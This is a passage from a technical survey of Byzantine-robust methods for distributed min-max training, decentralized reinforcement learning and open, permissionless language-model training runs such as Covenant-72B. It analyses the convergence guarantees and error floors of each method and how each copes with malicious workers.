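because the cross terms cancel. Every step moves the point further out, whatever the step size. With γ = 0.1 and a starting distance of 1, the distance is about 145 after 1,000 steps. Averaging all the points visited does not help, since Gidel and colleagues show that the average diverges as well. If the two sides take turns instead of moving together, the points stay bounded but never approach (0, 0).

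Extragradient, a method published by Galina Korpelevich in 1976, looks ahead before it moves:

1. Take a trial step to z̃ = z − γF(z).
2. Compute the field at z̃.
3. Go back to z and step from there, z ← z − γF(z̃).

For xy the result is x ← (1 − γ²)x − γy and y ← (1 − γ²)y + γx. The squared distance is now multiplied by

(1 − γ²)² + γ² = 1 − γ² + γ⁴,

which is below 1 for any γ between 0 and 1. For example, take γ = 0.5 and start at (1, 0). Descent-ascent moves to (1, 0.5), at a squared distance of 1.25. Extragradient computes the field at (1, 0.5), which is (0.5, −1), and moves from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.81. With γ = 0.1, 1,000 steps reduce the distance from 1 to about 0.007.

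Each extragradient step requires two field evaluations and, in distributed training, two exchanges of messages. The inward spiral also depends on exact evaluations. In *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient*, Mishchenko, Kovalev and colleagues (2019) note that an established version for noisy gradients diverges on a simple problem of this type when the parameters are unbounded, and they repair it by changing how the method samples examples.

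### Why the descent argument fails

A comparison in continuous time shows what goes wrong when the server's vector contains an error. Let the step size shrink to zero, so that the model follows a smooth path, and suppose the error is at most ε times as long as the true vector. (The reduction from Byzantine workers to inexact gradients used squared lengths, so ε² corresponds to its relative error κB².)

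In minimisation, as in the descent proof, the loss falls for every ε below 1, at a rate of at least (1 − ε)‖∇ℓ(x)‖².

The distance to the minimum can grow even while the loss falls. For ℓ(x, y) = 50x² + ½y², the gradient at (1, 10) is (100, 10), which is about 79 degrees from the direction pointing directly away from the minimum. An error 20% as large as the gradient is enough to move the path away from the minimum there. The loss still falls at at least 80% of its normal rate, so the path cannot keep moving away for long.

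The game xy has nothing to take the place of the loss. The exact path circles (0, 0) for ever, and no quantity can fall all the way round a circle, since after one turn the path is back where it started. Now add an outward error of relative size ε. The field at z is exactly as long as z, so the distance r from the solution grows at the rate εr, and

r(t) = r(0) · e^(εt).

The path diverges for any ε above zero, and at ε = 0.01 the distance doubles in about eleven turns. Descent-ascent with a positive step size does slightly worse because it drifts outwards even without errors. Extragradient tolerates some error because its look-ahead pulls the path inwards, offsetting outward errors up to a relative size of about γ/2 when γ is small.

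Strong monotonicity gives the distance a reason to shrink. The field's inward pull is at least μr and its length is at most Lr, so an error of relative size ε pushes outwards by at most εLr. Half the squared distance therefore changes at a rate of at most

−(μ − εL)r²,

and the path converges if ε < μ/L. In the game ½x² + 10xy − ½y² that means an error below about 10%. An attacker who can reach this threshold subtracts z = (x, y) from the field, which leaves the pure rotation (10y, −10x), and descent-ascent spirals out again.

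*On Solving Minimization and Min-Max Problems by First-Order Methods with Relative Error* (Vasin, Krivchenko and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same threshold applies to descent-ascent with ordinary step sizes. The method converges at a linear rate (the error shrinks by a constant factor per round) if the relative error is below μ/L. At μ/L or above, there is a game with one parameter on each side for which no constant step size achieves such a rate. The paper also shows that extragradient keeps its full speed with relative errors up to the order of √(μ/L).

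The lemma that treats the effect of Byzantine workers as gradient error still holds for min-max problems, because it applies whether or not the honest vectors are gradients. But the thresholds allow far less relative error than in minimisation. The table omits absolute error and, for extragradient, a constant factor.

| Method | Relative error ε allowed | κB² allowed | κB² for L/μ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
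| Gradient descent on a loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extragradient on a min-max problem | √(μ/L) | μ/L | 0.01 |
| Descent-ascent on a min-max problem | μ/L | (μ/L)² | 0.0001 |

No rule has a κ much below f/n. With B = 1 and L/μ = 100, the guarantee for descent-ascent would therefore cover at most about one Byzantine worker in 10,000. This is a worst case, and the two main papers on Byzantine workers in min-max training avoid it by assuming B = 0.

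### A first robust method for min-max problems

Adibi, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Statistical Min-Max Learning in the Presence of Byzantine Agents*, gave the first formal guarantees for this setting. Their method, robust distributed extragradient or RDEG, replaces both averages in extragradient with a robust estimate:

1. The server sends z to the workers. Each honest worker draws an example and returns its gradients with respect to x and y.
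2. The server combines the messages robustly and takes a trial step to z̃.
3. The workers draw new examples and return their gradients at z̃.
4. The server combines these robustly and takes the real step from z.

The parameters x and y must stay in bounded sets. Whenever a step leaves them, the server moves to the nearest permitted point.

The robust estimate is a trimmed mean due to Gábor Lugosi and Shahar Mendelson, which works on one coordinate at a time. It differs from the trimmed mean of 2018, which discards the most extreme values:

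1. Split the n values into two equal halves.
2. Sort the first half, and take as limits the values that lie a fraction q from the bottom and a fraction q from the top.
3. Replace any value in the second half that lies beyond a limit by that limit, and average the second half.

The trimming fraction is q = 8f/n + 24 log(4/p)/n, where p is the permitted probability of failure. If the honest values have standard deviation s, then with probability at least 1 − p the estimate is off by at most the order of

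s · (√(f/n) + √(log(1/p)/n)).

This needs no assumption about the noise beyond its variance, but it restricts f. The lower limit is below the upper one only when q is less than one half, so f/n must be less than 1/16. Adibi and colleagues suggest that other estimators could tolerate more Byzantine workers under stronger assumptions about the noise.

The method also needs many workers. The theorems require n ≥ 48 log(16dT²), where d is the number of parameters on the side that has more and T is the number of rounds. For d = 100 and T = 1,024, that is about 1,020 workers. At that size the second part of q is one half, so the formula allows no Byzantine workers. If one worker in 32 is Byzantine, q falls below one half only with more than about 2,040 workers. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of d, whereas the 2018 theorem for the coordinate-wise median required more honest workers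 than parameters. This slow growth is possible because honest workers draw new examples for every message, so the proof can treat each round separately, conditional on the history.

Every honest worker must also draw from the same source, which excludes the hospitals with different patients.

### How Adibi and colleagues measure progress

Their first theorem covers functions that are smooth, convex in x and concave in y, a class that includes xy. Progress here means a smaller primal-dual gap. At a point (x̄, ȳ) the gap is

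max over y of f(x̄, y) − min over x of f(x, ȳ),

which adds up what each side could gain by changing its own parameters while the other side stays put. It is zero only at a saddle point. For xy with both parameters between −1 and 1, the gap is |x̄| + |ȳ|. At (1, 0) it equals 1, although f has the same value there as at the solution.

Let D be the larger diameter of the two permitted sets and σ the noise level. With a step size γ of at most 1/(2L), the average of the trial points after T rounds has a gap of at most

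D²/(γT) + (order of) σD · (√(f/n) + √(1/n)),

up to logarithms and with probability at least 1 − 1/T. The second term is the floor, and its √(1/n) part shows that honest workers still benefit from pooling their data.

Adibi and colleagues call the rate near-optimal, but the lower bound they cite for the damage by Byzantine workers is of order f/n, which is ten times smaller than √(f/n) when 1% of workers are Byzantine. That bound assumes Gaussian noise. For noise with only a bounded variance, Karimireddy and colleagues showed that a squared error of order f/n times the variance is unavoidable, so the error itself is of order √(f/n), which agrees with the rate.

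This theorem needs the bounded sets because D appears in the floor. They limit how far a persistent outward error can push the parameters. On xy with unbounded parameters, an error of fixed length e that always points outwards drives the continuous path ever farther from the solution. The same error keeps extragradient about 2e/γ from the solution, which is 20e for γ = 0.1.

Their second theorem assumes μ-strong convexity in x and μ-strong concavity in y, and bounds the distance to the solution itself. With γ = 1/(4L), the squared distance after T rounds is at most

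2e^(−μT/(4L)) · D² + (order of) (σD/μ) · (√(f/n) + √(1/n)).

(The theorem as printed defines its condition number as μ/L, but the proof requires L/μ, so the formula here uses L/μ.) Convergence is now exponentially fast. The floor still contains D because the proof multiplies the aggregation error by the largest possible distance.

Adibi and colleagues simulated a game with ten parameters on each side and a bilinear coupling like that in xy. With 100 workers, about 6% of them Byzantine, ordinary extragradient moved away from the saddle point, while RDEG settled near it. As the theorem predicts, the remaining gap grew with the noise and the share of Byzantine workers, and shrank with more workers.

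### Any robust rule, and different data

Tupitsa and colleagues removed several of these restrictions. Their first two methods work with any aggregation rule that meets the standard of Karimireddy and colleagues, an expected squared error of at most c · (f/n) · ρ², where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. After bucketing, the geometric median meets this standard when fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine, and Krum does when fewer than a quarter are. The parameters need not lie in bounded sets, and honest workers may hold different data as long as the spread of their fields is at most G² at every z.

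Assuming a constant G and a constant bound σ² on the noise is a strong assumption when z is unconstrained. Loizou and colleagues observe that, for quadratic functions, the noise typically grows without limit as the norm of z grows. They replaced the constant bound with a weaker condition, but only for methods without Byzantine workers.

The simpler method, SGDA-RA, replaces the average in gradient descent-ascent with a robust rule. Its proof assumes quasi-strong monotonicity and star-cocoercivity, and it tracks the squared distance to z* instead of the loss used in the descent proof. In what follows, g is the honest average, v is the server's vector, and e = v − g is the aggregation error.

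1. Expanding the square gives ‖z − γv − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² − 2γ⟨v, z − z*⟩ + γ²‖v‖².
2. Since v = g + e, the last term is at most 2γ²‖g‖² + 2γ²‖e‖². Star-cocoercivity bounds the expected value of ‖g‖² by ℓ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ + σ²/(n − f).
3. If γ ≤ 1/(2ℓ), this uses up at most half of the inward pull 2γ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩. By quasi-strong monotonicity, the other half is at least γμ‖z − z*‖².
4. The error's part of the inner product satisfies −2γ⟨e, z − z*⟩ ≤ (γμ/2)‖z − z*‖² + (2γ/μ)‖e‖². This cancels half of the remaining pull.
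5. In expectation, the new squared distance is therefore at most (1 − γμ/2) times the old one, plus 2γ²σ²/(n − f) + 2(γ/μ + γ²) · c(f/n)ρ².

Repeating this for T rounds gives

E‖z_T − z*‖² ≤ (1 − γμ/2)ᵀ · ‖z₀ − z*‖² + 4γσ²/(μ(n − f)) + 4γc(f/n)ρ²/μ + 4c(f/n)ρ²/μ²,

with ρ² = 24σ² + 12G². (The published theorem has the constants 2, 2 and 1 where its proof yields 4, 4 and 4.)

The first term is the influence of the starting point, which decays exponentially. The second is the noise of averaging over honest workers, which would be present without any attack. The third and fourth come from the aggregation error. The second and third terms shrink with the step size γ, but the fourth does not depend on it.

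Suppose n = 100, f = 10, σ = μ = c = 1, ℓ = 10 and all workers share the same data, so that G = 0. Reducing γ from 0.05 to 0.005 lowers the second term from 0.002 to 0.0002 and the third from 0.48 to 0.048, but the fourth stays at 9.6. Much of the 9.6 comes from a loose bound in the proof. Two honest vectors with the same mean have an expected squared distance of at most 2σ², so ρ² could be 2 instead of 24, which would reduce the fourth term to 0.8.

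### Extragradient with a robust rule

The second method, SEG-RA, applies a robust rule to both steps of extragradient. The trial step has size γ₁, and the real step is at most a quarter as long, γ₂ = βγ₁ with β ≤ 1/4. The theorem drops star-cocoercivity and assumes instead that F is Lipschitz. For γ₁ ≤ 1/(2μ + 2L),

E‖z_T − z*‖² ≤ (1 − μβγ₁/4)ᵀ · ‖z₀ − z*‖² + 8γ₁σ²/(μβ(n − f)) + 8γ₁c(f/n)ρ²/(βμ) + 16c(f/n)ρ²/μ².

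The terms have the same meaning as before, and the last term again does not depend on the step size. It is four times as large as the corresponding term for SGDA-RA, so extragradient has no better guarantee of accuracy.

SEG-RA can need far fewer rounds than SGDA-RA. Ignoring logarithms and some smaller terms, SGDA-RA needs on the order of ℓ/μ rounds and SEG-RA on the order of L/μ. Since ℓ can be as large as L²/μ, a problem with L/μ = 100 may take on the order of 10,000 rounds with SGDA-RA and 100 with SEG-RA, though each round of SEG-RA computes two sets of gradients. If the field rotates little, ℓ is close to L and SGDA-RA, the simpler method, is probably the better choice.

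### Exact gradients and noisy ones

When honest workers compute their fields exactly, the results for minimisation transfer almost unchanged. Setting σ = 0 and letting T grow, both methods end up within a distance of order

√(c · f/n) · G/μ

of the solution. No method can improve on this order in general. Any lower bound for minimisation applies here too, because minimisation is a special case, and Tupitsa and colleagues take theirs from *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), the paper by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi that proposed bucketing. Rotation therefore does not have to cost any accuracy, at least up to constants. The constants are large. When Byzantine workers are rare and the step size is small, the bound on the squared distance for SGDA-RA is about 190c times what the two-explanations argument shows to be unavoidable.

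Noise is more of a problem, because the last term in both theorems leaves a squared distance to the solution of order c(f/n)σ²/μ² even if all workers have the same data. As in minimisation, this distance remains because an aggregation error of length e that always points away from the solution can hold the model e/μ away from it, whatever the step size.

Rotation changes which push is the most harmful. In the game ½x² + 10xy − ½y², a push of strength 0.1 in one fixed direction shifts the resting point by only 0.1/L ≈ 0.01, because the rotation keeps turning the model away from that direction. A push that turns with the model, always pointing away from the solution, holds the model at a distance of 0.1/μ = 0.1. An attack that always shifts the gradients the same way, as "a little is enough" tends to, would therefore do less harm in this game than one that turns with the model, though the threat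 model allows both.

Better proofs cannot remove the noise term from these two methods, because neither keeps a memory of individual workers. The lower bound for such permutation-invariant methods is of the same order as that term, (f/n)σ²/μ² in squared distance, so only larger batches can bring them closer to the solution. To halve the distance, SGDA-RA and SEG-RA need batches four times as large. RDEG's bound requires batches 16 times as large, because its squared distance is proportional to σ instead of σ².

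Tupitsa and colleagues compared the methods on a quadratic game with 150 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, under four attacks, including "a little is enough" and inner product manipulation. SGDA-RA and SEG-RA, using the geometric median with bucketing, did better than RDEG in several cases. The setup somewhat disadvantages RDEG, because its theorem requires more than 150 workers and, even without that requirement, would allow at most nine of the 150 to be Byzantine.

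## Momentum, random checks and the unsolved part of min-max training, 2023–2026

In minimisation, worker momentum removes the part of the error floor that comes from noise. Tupitsa and colleagues tried the same remedy on min-max problems by adding worker momentum to SGDA-RA, and called the result M-SGDA-RA. The newest gradient has weight α (1 − β in the earlier notation), so a small α gives past gradients more weight. Because the method keeps a memory of individual workers, the lower bound for permutation-invariant methods does not apply to it.

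The guarantee is disappointing. Under the assumptions used for SGDA-RA, a weighted average z̄ of the models visited during training satisfies

E‖z̄ − z*‖² ≤ (a term that decays exponentially) + 6γσ²/(μα²(n − f)) + 8γc(f/n)ρ²/(μα²) + 4c(f/n)ρ²/(μ²α²),

with ρ² = 24σ² + 12G² as before. The last term does not depend on the step size γ, so it is a floor. With α = 1, which means no memory, it equals the floor in the proof for SGDA-RA. With α = 0.1 it is 100 times higher. In the earlier example with 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, and σ = μ = c = 1, the floor rises from 9.6 to 960.

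Larger batches can still lower the error floor. But with α = 0.1, Tupitsa and colleagues' guarantee requires batches 100 times as large as for SGDA-RA and about 100 times as many rounds, ignoring constants. A longer memory improves the guarantee in minimisation but worsens it in min-max training.

### A weak proof or a real obstacle?

Part of the loss is easy to repair. The proof uses the spread of single gradients, but the workers send averages, which are less noisy. A lemma by Karimireddy and colleagues, quoted in the same paper, implies that the noise part of ρ² falls to 24ασ² after an initial phase. This lowers the floor in the example from 960 to 96, still ten times the floor without momentum.

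The rest comes from the proof measuring progress by the distance to the solution. Only the newest gradient is guaranteed to pull towards the solution from the model's current position. That gradient has weight α, so the guaranteed pull is proportional to αμ instead of μ, while the aggregation error keeps its full weight. Balancing the error against this weaker pull divides the error term by α, and adding up the rounds divides it by α again.

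Older gradients also point towards the solution, but from the model's earlier positions. According to Tupitsa and colleagues, the best analyses of momentum for convex minimisation assume that the server's vector is correct on average. A robust rule cannot guarantee this, since attackers can bias its output the same way in every round. Proofs that track distance to the solution therefore face this difficulty even for convex losses. The successful proofs for non-convex minimisation track the loss instead, but a min-max problem has no equivalent loss to track.

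Rotation means that momentum with a long memory needs smaller step sizes. In the game ½x² + 10xy − ½y², the field turns as the model moves, so old gradients point in outdated directions. Without noise or attackers, descent-ascent converges on this game for step sizes below about 0.02, but with momentum at α = 0.1 the limit drops to about 0.001.

Smaller steps slow training but need not raise the noise floor. If the step size is far below the limit, an aggregation error of length e can hold the model only about e/μ from the solution in this game, whatever α is. When workers share their data, α = 0.1 makes the noise variance 19 times smaller, and the bounds on e² and the squared distance shrink by the same factor. This calculation covers only one linear game, but it suggests that the division by α² is a weakness of the proof. No lower bound shows that momentum must leave a noise floor in min-max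 training, and Tupitsa and colleagues say they do not know whether large batches are necessary.

### Catching false gradients by recomputing them

Their other approach gives up robust aggregation. The server takes the ordinary average, and workers chosen at random recompute each other's gradients. Tupitsa and colleagues adapted the idea from work on minimisation published in 2022. In their method SGDA-CC, a round goes like this:

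1. Each active worker draws its examples using a random seed that the server shared before training, and sends its gradient. Anyone who knows the seed can work out which examples the worker should have used.
2. The server averages the gradients. It accepts the average if at least half of them lie within Cσ of it, where C is a constant. Otherwise the workers draw new examples and try again.
3. The server steps against the accepted average.
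4. The server picks 2m workers at random and puts them in pairs. One worker in each pair, the checker, spends the next round recomputing the gradient that the other has just sent.
5. If the two results differ, the server removes both workers from training for good.

Two honest workers with the same model, seed and data get the same gradient, so a mismatch means at least one of the pair is Byzantine. The server cannot tell which, so it removes both. A Byzantine checker can falsely accuse an honest worker, but it is removed too, so the checks never remove more honest workers than Byzantine ones. With 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, the checks remove at most four honest workers and leave at least 12.

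(On real hardware, honest machines can differ in the last digits of a result. A practical version would probably need a tolerance, and small lies could hide inside it.)

The acceptance test limits the damage an attacker can do before a check catches it. One huge vector moves the average away from most of the gradients, so the server rejects that average. A less extreme false gradient can pass, but the expected squared error of an accepted average is at most qσ², where q = 2C² + 12 + 12/(n − 2f − m). The proof assumes that at most a quarter of the workers are Byzantine.

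An attacker can still cause delays by continuing to send huge vectors, which make every average fail the test until a check removes the attacker. The round counts in the theorems do not include these repeated attempts.

### Why the error can go to zero

The Byzantine workers know everything except when the server will check them. In each round, the server picks a given worker for checking with probability of about m/n, and the checker is honest with probability of about 1 − f/n. With 150 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, and one check per round, a Byzantine worker can send about 173 false gradients on average before the server removes it. If the attackers take turns, they can corrupt about 3,460 rounds between them. (The published proof leaves out the chance that the checker is Byzantine and arrives at nf/m = 3,000, which only changes a constant.)

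Robust aggregation lets the attackers add a small error in every round for ever. With checks, the number of bad rounds has a finite average, and the harm done in each is proportional to the step size. For γ ≤ 1/(2ℓ), the result after T rounds is

E‖z_T − z*‖² ≤ (1 − γμ/2)ᵀ · ‖z₀ − z*‖² + 4γσ²/(μ(n − 2f − m)) + (2qσ²nf/m)(γ/μ + γ²).

Every term after the first shrinks with the step size γ, so the method can reach any accuracy if γ is small enough, even when each worker draws only one example per round. This was the first such guarantee for variational inequalities with Byzantine workers.

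The step size γ may have to be very small. For the same 150 workers, with σ = μ = 1 and C = 1, the part of the bound due to Byzantine workers is about 85,000γ, while honest noise contributes about 0.04γ. Reducing the Byzantine part to 0.01 requires a step size of about 10⁻⁷. The Byzantine part grows with more workers, and Tupitsa and colleagues note that the bound scales worse with n than training on a single machine.

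### Restarting with smaller steps

R-SGDA-CC, the restarted version of SGDA-CC, runs in stages. Each stage starts from the average of the models from the previous stage and runs long enough to halve the expected squared distance to the solution.

The gain comes from considering the combined effect of all the false gradients. A false gradient that passes the test typically moves the model by at most on the order of γσ, so together they move it by about γσnf/m. A stage succeeds if this is a modest fraction of the remaining distance, so the step size only has to shrink in proportion to that distance, whereas the bound for a fixed step size requires it to shrink with the square of the distance.

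To reach an expected squared distance of ε from a starting distance of at most R, the restarted method needs a number of rounds of order

(ℓ/μ) · log(R²/ε) + σ²/(μ²(n − 2f − m)ε) + nfσ/(mμ√ε).

The last two terms of the published total have a lower power of μ than the sum of the stage lengths gives. Without restarts, the Byzantine term is σ²nf/(mμ²ε). In the example with 150 workers, restarts reduce this term from 300,000 rounds to 30,000 at ε = 0.01.

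As ε goes to zero, the middle term dominates. When f and m are small, this term is close to the number of rounds needed without Byzantine workers, so Tupitsa and colleagues conclude that the method matches ordinary training once ε is small enough. In the example, however, the middle term exceeds the Byzantine term only when ε is below about 10⁻¹¹. At ε = 0.01, the middle term is about one round and the Byzantine term is 30,000. Ten checks per round instead of one would reduce the Byzantine term to 3,000.

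The same checks work with extragradient. R-SEG-CC replaces ℓ/μ in the formula with L/μ, the same improvement as for SEG-RA. Both restarted methods need estimates of σ, μ and R to set their schedules, and the acceptance test also needs σ. The geometric median with bucketing requires none of these estimates.

### Fields that are only monotone

Extragradient with checks, SEG-CC, also has a guarantee for Lipschitz fields that are merely monotone, such as the field of xy. Progress here means a smaller gap, defined as the largest value of ⟨F(u), z̄ − u⟩ over all points u within R of the solution, where z̄ is the average of the trial points. For xy this gap is R times the distance from z̄ to (0, 0). If m is small compared with n, bringing the expected gap down to ε takes a number of rounds of order

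LR²/ε + σ²R²/(nε²) + σn²R/(mε).

The method of Adibi and colleagues requires the parameters to stay in bounded sets, but SEG-CC does not. SGDA-CC has a similar guarantee, with ℓ in place of L, if the field is also star-cocoercive. The objective xy does not meet this condition.

If the field is star-cocoercive but not monotone, SGDA-CC still ensures that the squared norm of the field, averaged over the iterates, is small. This resembles the guarantee for non-convex minimisation.

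### What checking costs

With 150 workers and one check per round, recomputation takes less than 1% of the workers' time. Draco, the coding method from 2018, would also work for min-max problems without a new proof, because its server recovers the exact sum of the gradients. But with f = 20 it computes every gradient 41 times. Checking takes less computation because it lets some false results through and relies on permanently removing the workers that send them. An attacker who could rejoin under a new name would defeat it, so participants need fixed identities.

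The more serious restriction is that all workers need access to the same dataset, as with Draco, because a checker must be able to load the other worker's examples.

### Experiments

Tupitsa and colleagues tested momentum and checks on the same quadratic game they used for SGDA-RA and SEG-RA, with 20 of 150 workers Byzantine. The game is the average of 1,000 random terms whose curvature lies between 0.1 and 100, which gives a condition number of 1,000. All methods used a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁵. M-SGDA-RA used α = 0.1, and the methods with checks made one check per round.

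The table shows the reported ranking for this game and for a second test, adversarial training on MNIST with 20 workers, four of them Byzantine. Bit flipping usually means sending the gradient with its sign reversed.

| Attack | Quadratic game | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Bit flipping | checks best, then momentum | checks best, momentum close behind |
| Inner product manipulation | checks best, then momentum | checks best, momentum close behind |
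| "A little is enough" | checks best, then momentum | checks best, momentum close behind |
| Random noise | checks best, then momentum | not tested |
| False labels | not applicable | checks best, momentum close behind |

Momentum therefore helped in practice, although its guarantee is worse than that of SGDA-RA. This fits the suspicion that the proof is too pessimistic.

The quadratic game is probably easier than its condition number of 1,000 suggests, because that number describes the individual terms, not their average. If Tupitsa and colleagues drew each term's axes independently, as their description implies, the steep directions of some terms offset the flat directions of others, and the average has nearly the same curvature in every direction. In that case, the experiment is weak evidence about games with strong rotation, where momentum needs much smaller steps.

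Further runs used 20 workers, four of them Byzantine, and batches of 1, 10 and 100 examples. Only one attacker acted per round against the methods with checks. This strategy lets the attackers corrupt as many rounds as possible, because acting together would expose several of them at once.

The MNIST test compared SGDA-CC, M-SGDA-RA, SGDA-RA and the method of Adibi and colleagues. Training lasted 50 epochs (passes through the data) with batches of 32. SGDA-CC had the lowest validation error, averaged over three runs.

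This test, too, involves little conflict between the two sides. It adds the same disturbance v to every image, and the objective subtracts 50‖v‖². With the step size of 0.01 that Tupitsa and colleagues used, each step of plain descent-ascent cancels the old disturbance exactly and replaces it with 0.01 times the latest loss gradient. The disturbance never builds up, so the problem is probably close to ordinary minimisation, where momentum is known to work.

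They also trained a GAN on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, two of them Byzantine. Each worker ran Adam, a standard optimiser, and sent its accumulated step after updating both networks. To repeat the work, checkers had to restore the earlier state of the model and the optimiser. SGDA-CC produced better images than SGDA-RA, most clearly under the "a little is enough" attack, and without an attack the checks slowed convergence only slightly. The GAN is a harder and more realistic game, but the comparison comes from a single run, and none of the theorems cover it.

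### Games between separate players

Papers up to December 2026 seem to contain no later robust method for min-max training with a server, and none with a guarantee for GANs. The same is true of bilevel training, in which one training problem sits inside another, as when an outer loop tunes the settings of an inner one. Work on related problems has continued, mostly in control theory, where participants exchange messages over a network without a server.

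*Decentralized online stochastic generalized Nash Equilibrium seeking for multi-cluster games* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies competing clusters of agents. The clusters could be power companies, each running several plants. Each cluster tries to lower the average cost of its honest members, which also depends on what the other clusters decide. The clusters also share some constraints. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, where no cluster can gain by changing only its own decisions. A saddle point of a min-max problem is the special case with two players who have opposite objectives.

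Byzantine agents are harder to exclude here than in minimisation. The honest average loss leaves out their data, but in a game their decisions enter the honest agents' own cost functions. Each honest agent therefore keeps estimates of the others' decisions. The algorithm combines these estimates with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean and a variance-reduction method called SVRG. Liu and colleagues assume that

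- the agents know an upper limit b on the number of Byzantine agents, though not which agents they are
- each honest agent receives messages from at least 2b + 1 others, and the network stays connected enough after the agents discard suspicious messages
- decisions lie in bounded convex sets
- costs are convex in a cluster's own decisions, and their gradients are smooth and correct on average
- the field formed by the clusters' gradients is strongly monotone

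Costs may change from round to round, and agents learn them only after deciding. Liu and colleagues prove that expected regret (the extra cost compared with a benchmark) and expected constraint violation grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so their averages per round tend to zero. They define both measures to reduce the influence of Byzantine decisions, so the result is not directly comparable with a bound on the distance to the solution. Strong monotonicity also excludes games like xy.

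Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Distributed Algorithm for Aggregative Games in Malicious Environment*, weaken the threat model instead. They study aggregative games, in which each player's cost depends on its own decision and on a total or average over all players. Besides exchanging messages, honest players receive random observations of how trustworthy the others are, which the usual Byzantine model does not provide. They prove that their algorithm converges in this setting.

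### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Agents that share a reward have no opponent, but learning the values of actions is still not plain minimisation. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) proves that all agents learn the exact optimal values with probability one, whereas earlier methods typically reached only near-optimal ones. In its model, the attacker corrupts messages on the links between agents, but the agents are honest. Each agent uses information from its neighbours' neighbours to validate what it receives. This requires a network with enough redundant connections, a condition that can be verified in polynomial time.

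*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the same kind of attack on actor-critic methods, in which one component chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their value. If rewards are bounded, all agents almost surely come to agree on the critic. As with random checks, these results depend on redundancy to distinguish false information from true.

Policy-gradient methods are closer to ordinary minimisation because they adjust a decision rule to raise a single expected reward. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) uses workers only in rounds with large batches, where the server filters their estimates robustly. In the other rounds, the server collects a small batch itself. The analysis suggests that the bias from robust filtering would outweigh the benefit of the workers' extra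 data in these rounds. Min-max training has much the same difficulty with small batches, but a server without its own data cannot avoid it this way.

### Which min-max problems have a guarantee

The next table covers training with a server. "Any accuracy" means the error can be made as small as desired. The entries also assume bounded noise and a Lipschitz or star-cocoercive field.

| Data and field | Small batches, no recomputation | Large batches, no recomputation | Small batches, random checks |
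|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, quasi-strongly monotone | noise floor | any accuracy | any accuracy |
| Same data, merely monotone | noise floor, bounded parameters only | any accuracy, bounded parameters only | any accuracy |
| Same data, neither property | none found | none found | small field on average, if star-cocoercive |
| Different data, quasi-strongly monotone | floor from noise and heterogeneity | floor from heterogeneity, of the best possible order | not applicable |
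| Different data, merely monotone or neither | none found | none found | not applicable |

The entries for bounded parameters come from the method of Adibi and colleagues, which tolerates the smallest share of Byzantine workers.

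## Language models trained across untrusted machines, 2025–2026

Most of the experiments so far used small models on computers that one research group controlled. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on computers that belong to many people and communicate over the internet. Some of these systems let strangers join and pay them for useful work, which gives people a reason to cheat.

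The machines may exchange updates to the whole model, intermediate results from a few of its layers, or written answers. Robust averaging needs several vectors that estimate the same quantity, so how much of the theory applies depends on what the machines send. Nearly all the evidence comes from organisations that develop these systems.

### Updates to the whole model

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) described the largest training run of this kind up to that time. Covenant AI, where the researchers mainly work, organised the run. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could join without approval. An average of 16.9 participants, or peers, and at most 20, contributed to each round. At least 70 contributed over the whole run.

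Sending a full gradient after every step would take far too long over the internet, so the peers communicated only after every 30 steps:

1. Each peer starts from the shared model and trains it alone for 30 steps, using the optimiser AdamW on its own share of the data. This takes about 20 minutes.
2. The peer subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference, called a pseudo-gradient, plays the part of the gradient in ordinary SGD.
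3. The peer compresses the pseudo-gradient and uploads it. It adds whatever the compression left out to its next message.
4. All peers download the selected messages, average them and update the shared model.

The compression keeps the 64 largest values in each block of 4,096. Each kept value takes 2 bits, plus 12 for its position, so a block takes 64 · 14 = 896 bits. An uncompressed block, at 32 bits per value, would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. Compression therefore shrinks a message for the whole model from 288 gigabytes to about 2.

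The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 80.6% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6% and 84.3%. Open participation evidently did not ruin the model, but the *Covenant-72B* report does not measure how many peers tried to cause harm, so the run is not a test of resistance to attack.

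This design is the closest of the three to the theory. Each message is a vector for the whole model, and the definition of κ applies to any vectors, so a robust rule with coefficient κ would keep the result close to the honest average. The convergence proofs are harder to carry over because the lemma about inexact gradients requires gradients computed at the current model. A pseudo-gradient combines 30 steps, each taken at a different model, and AdamW rescales every coordinate at each step.

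The Covenant-72B run did not use a robust rule. The peers rescaled the messages relative to their median length and took the plain average. The rescaling stops one huge vector from ruining the model, but the rule has no finite κ. If 19 honest peers all send v and an attacker sends −v, the honest spread is zero, yet the average is 0.9v instead of v.

Noise makes this worse. Suppose 18 honest vectors each have length 1 but are mostly noise, so their average has length 0.1. They contribute 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09 to the average of all 20 vectors. Two attackers that send vectors of length 1 pointing opposite to the honest average contribute 0.1, which is enough to reverse the update. The run therefore depended on keeping such messages out of the average.

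### Scoring each contribution

That was the job of Gauntlet, a system first used to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025). Gauntlet's developers at Templar AI co-wrote the paper, as did a co-founder of Bittensor, the blockchain network that Gauntlet runs on and that pays peers in cryptocurrency.

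A validator, which holds the shared model and some training data, tries out a peer's pseudo-gradient Δ and measures how much it lowers the loss on a random sample D:

score = L(x, D) − L(x − bΔ, D),

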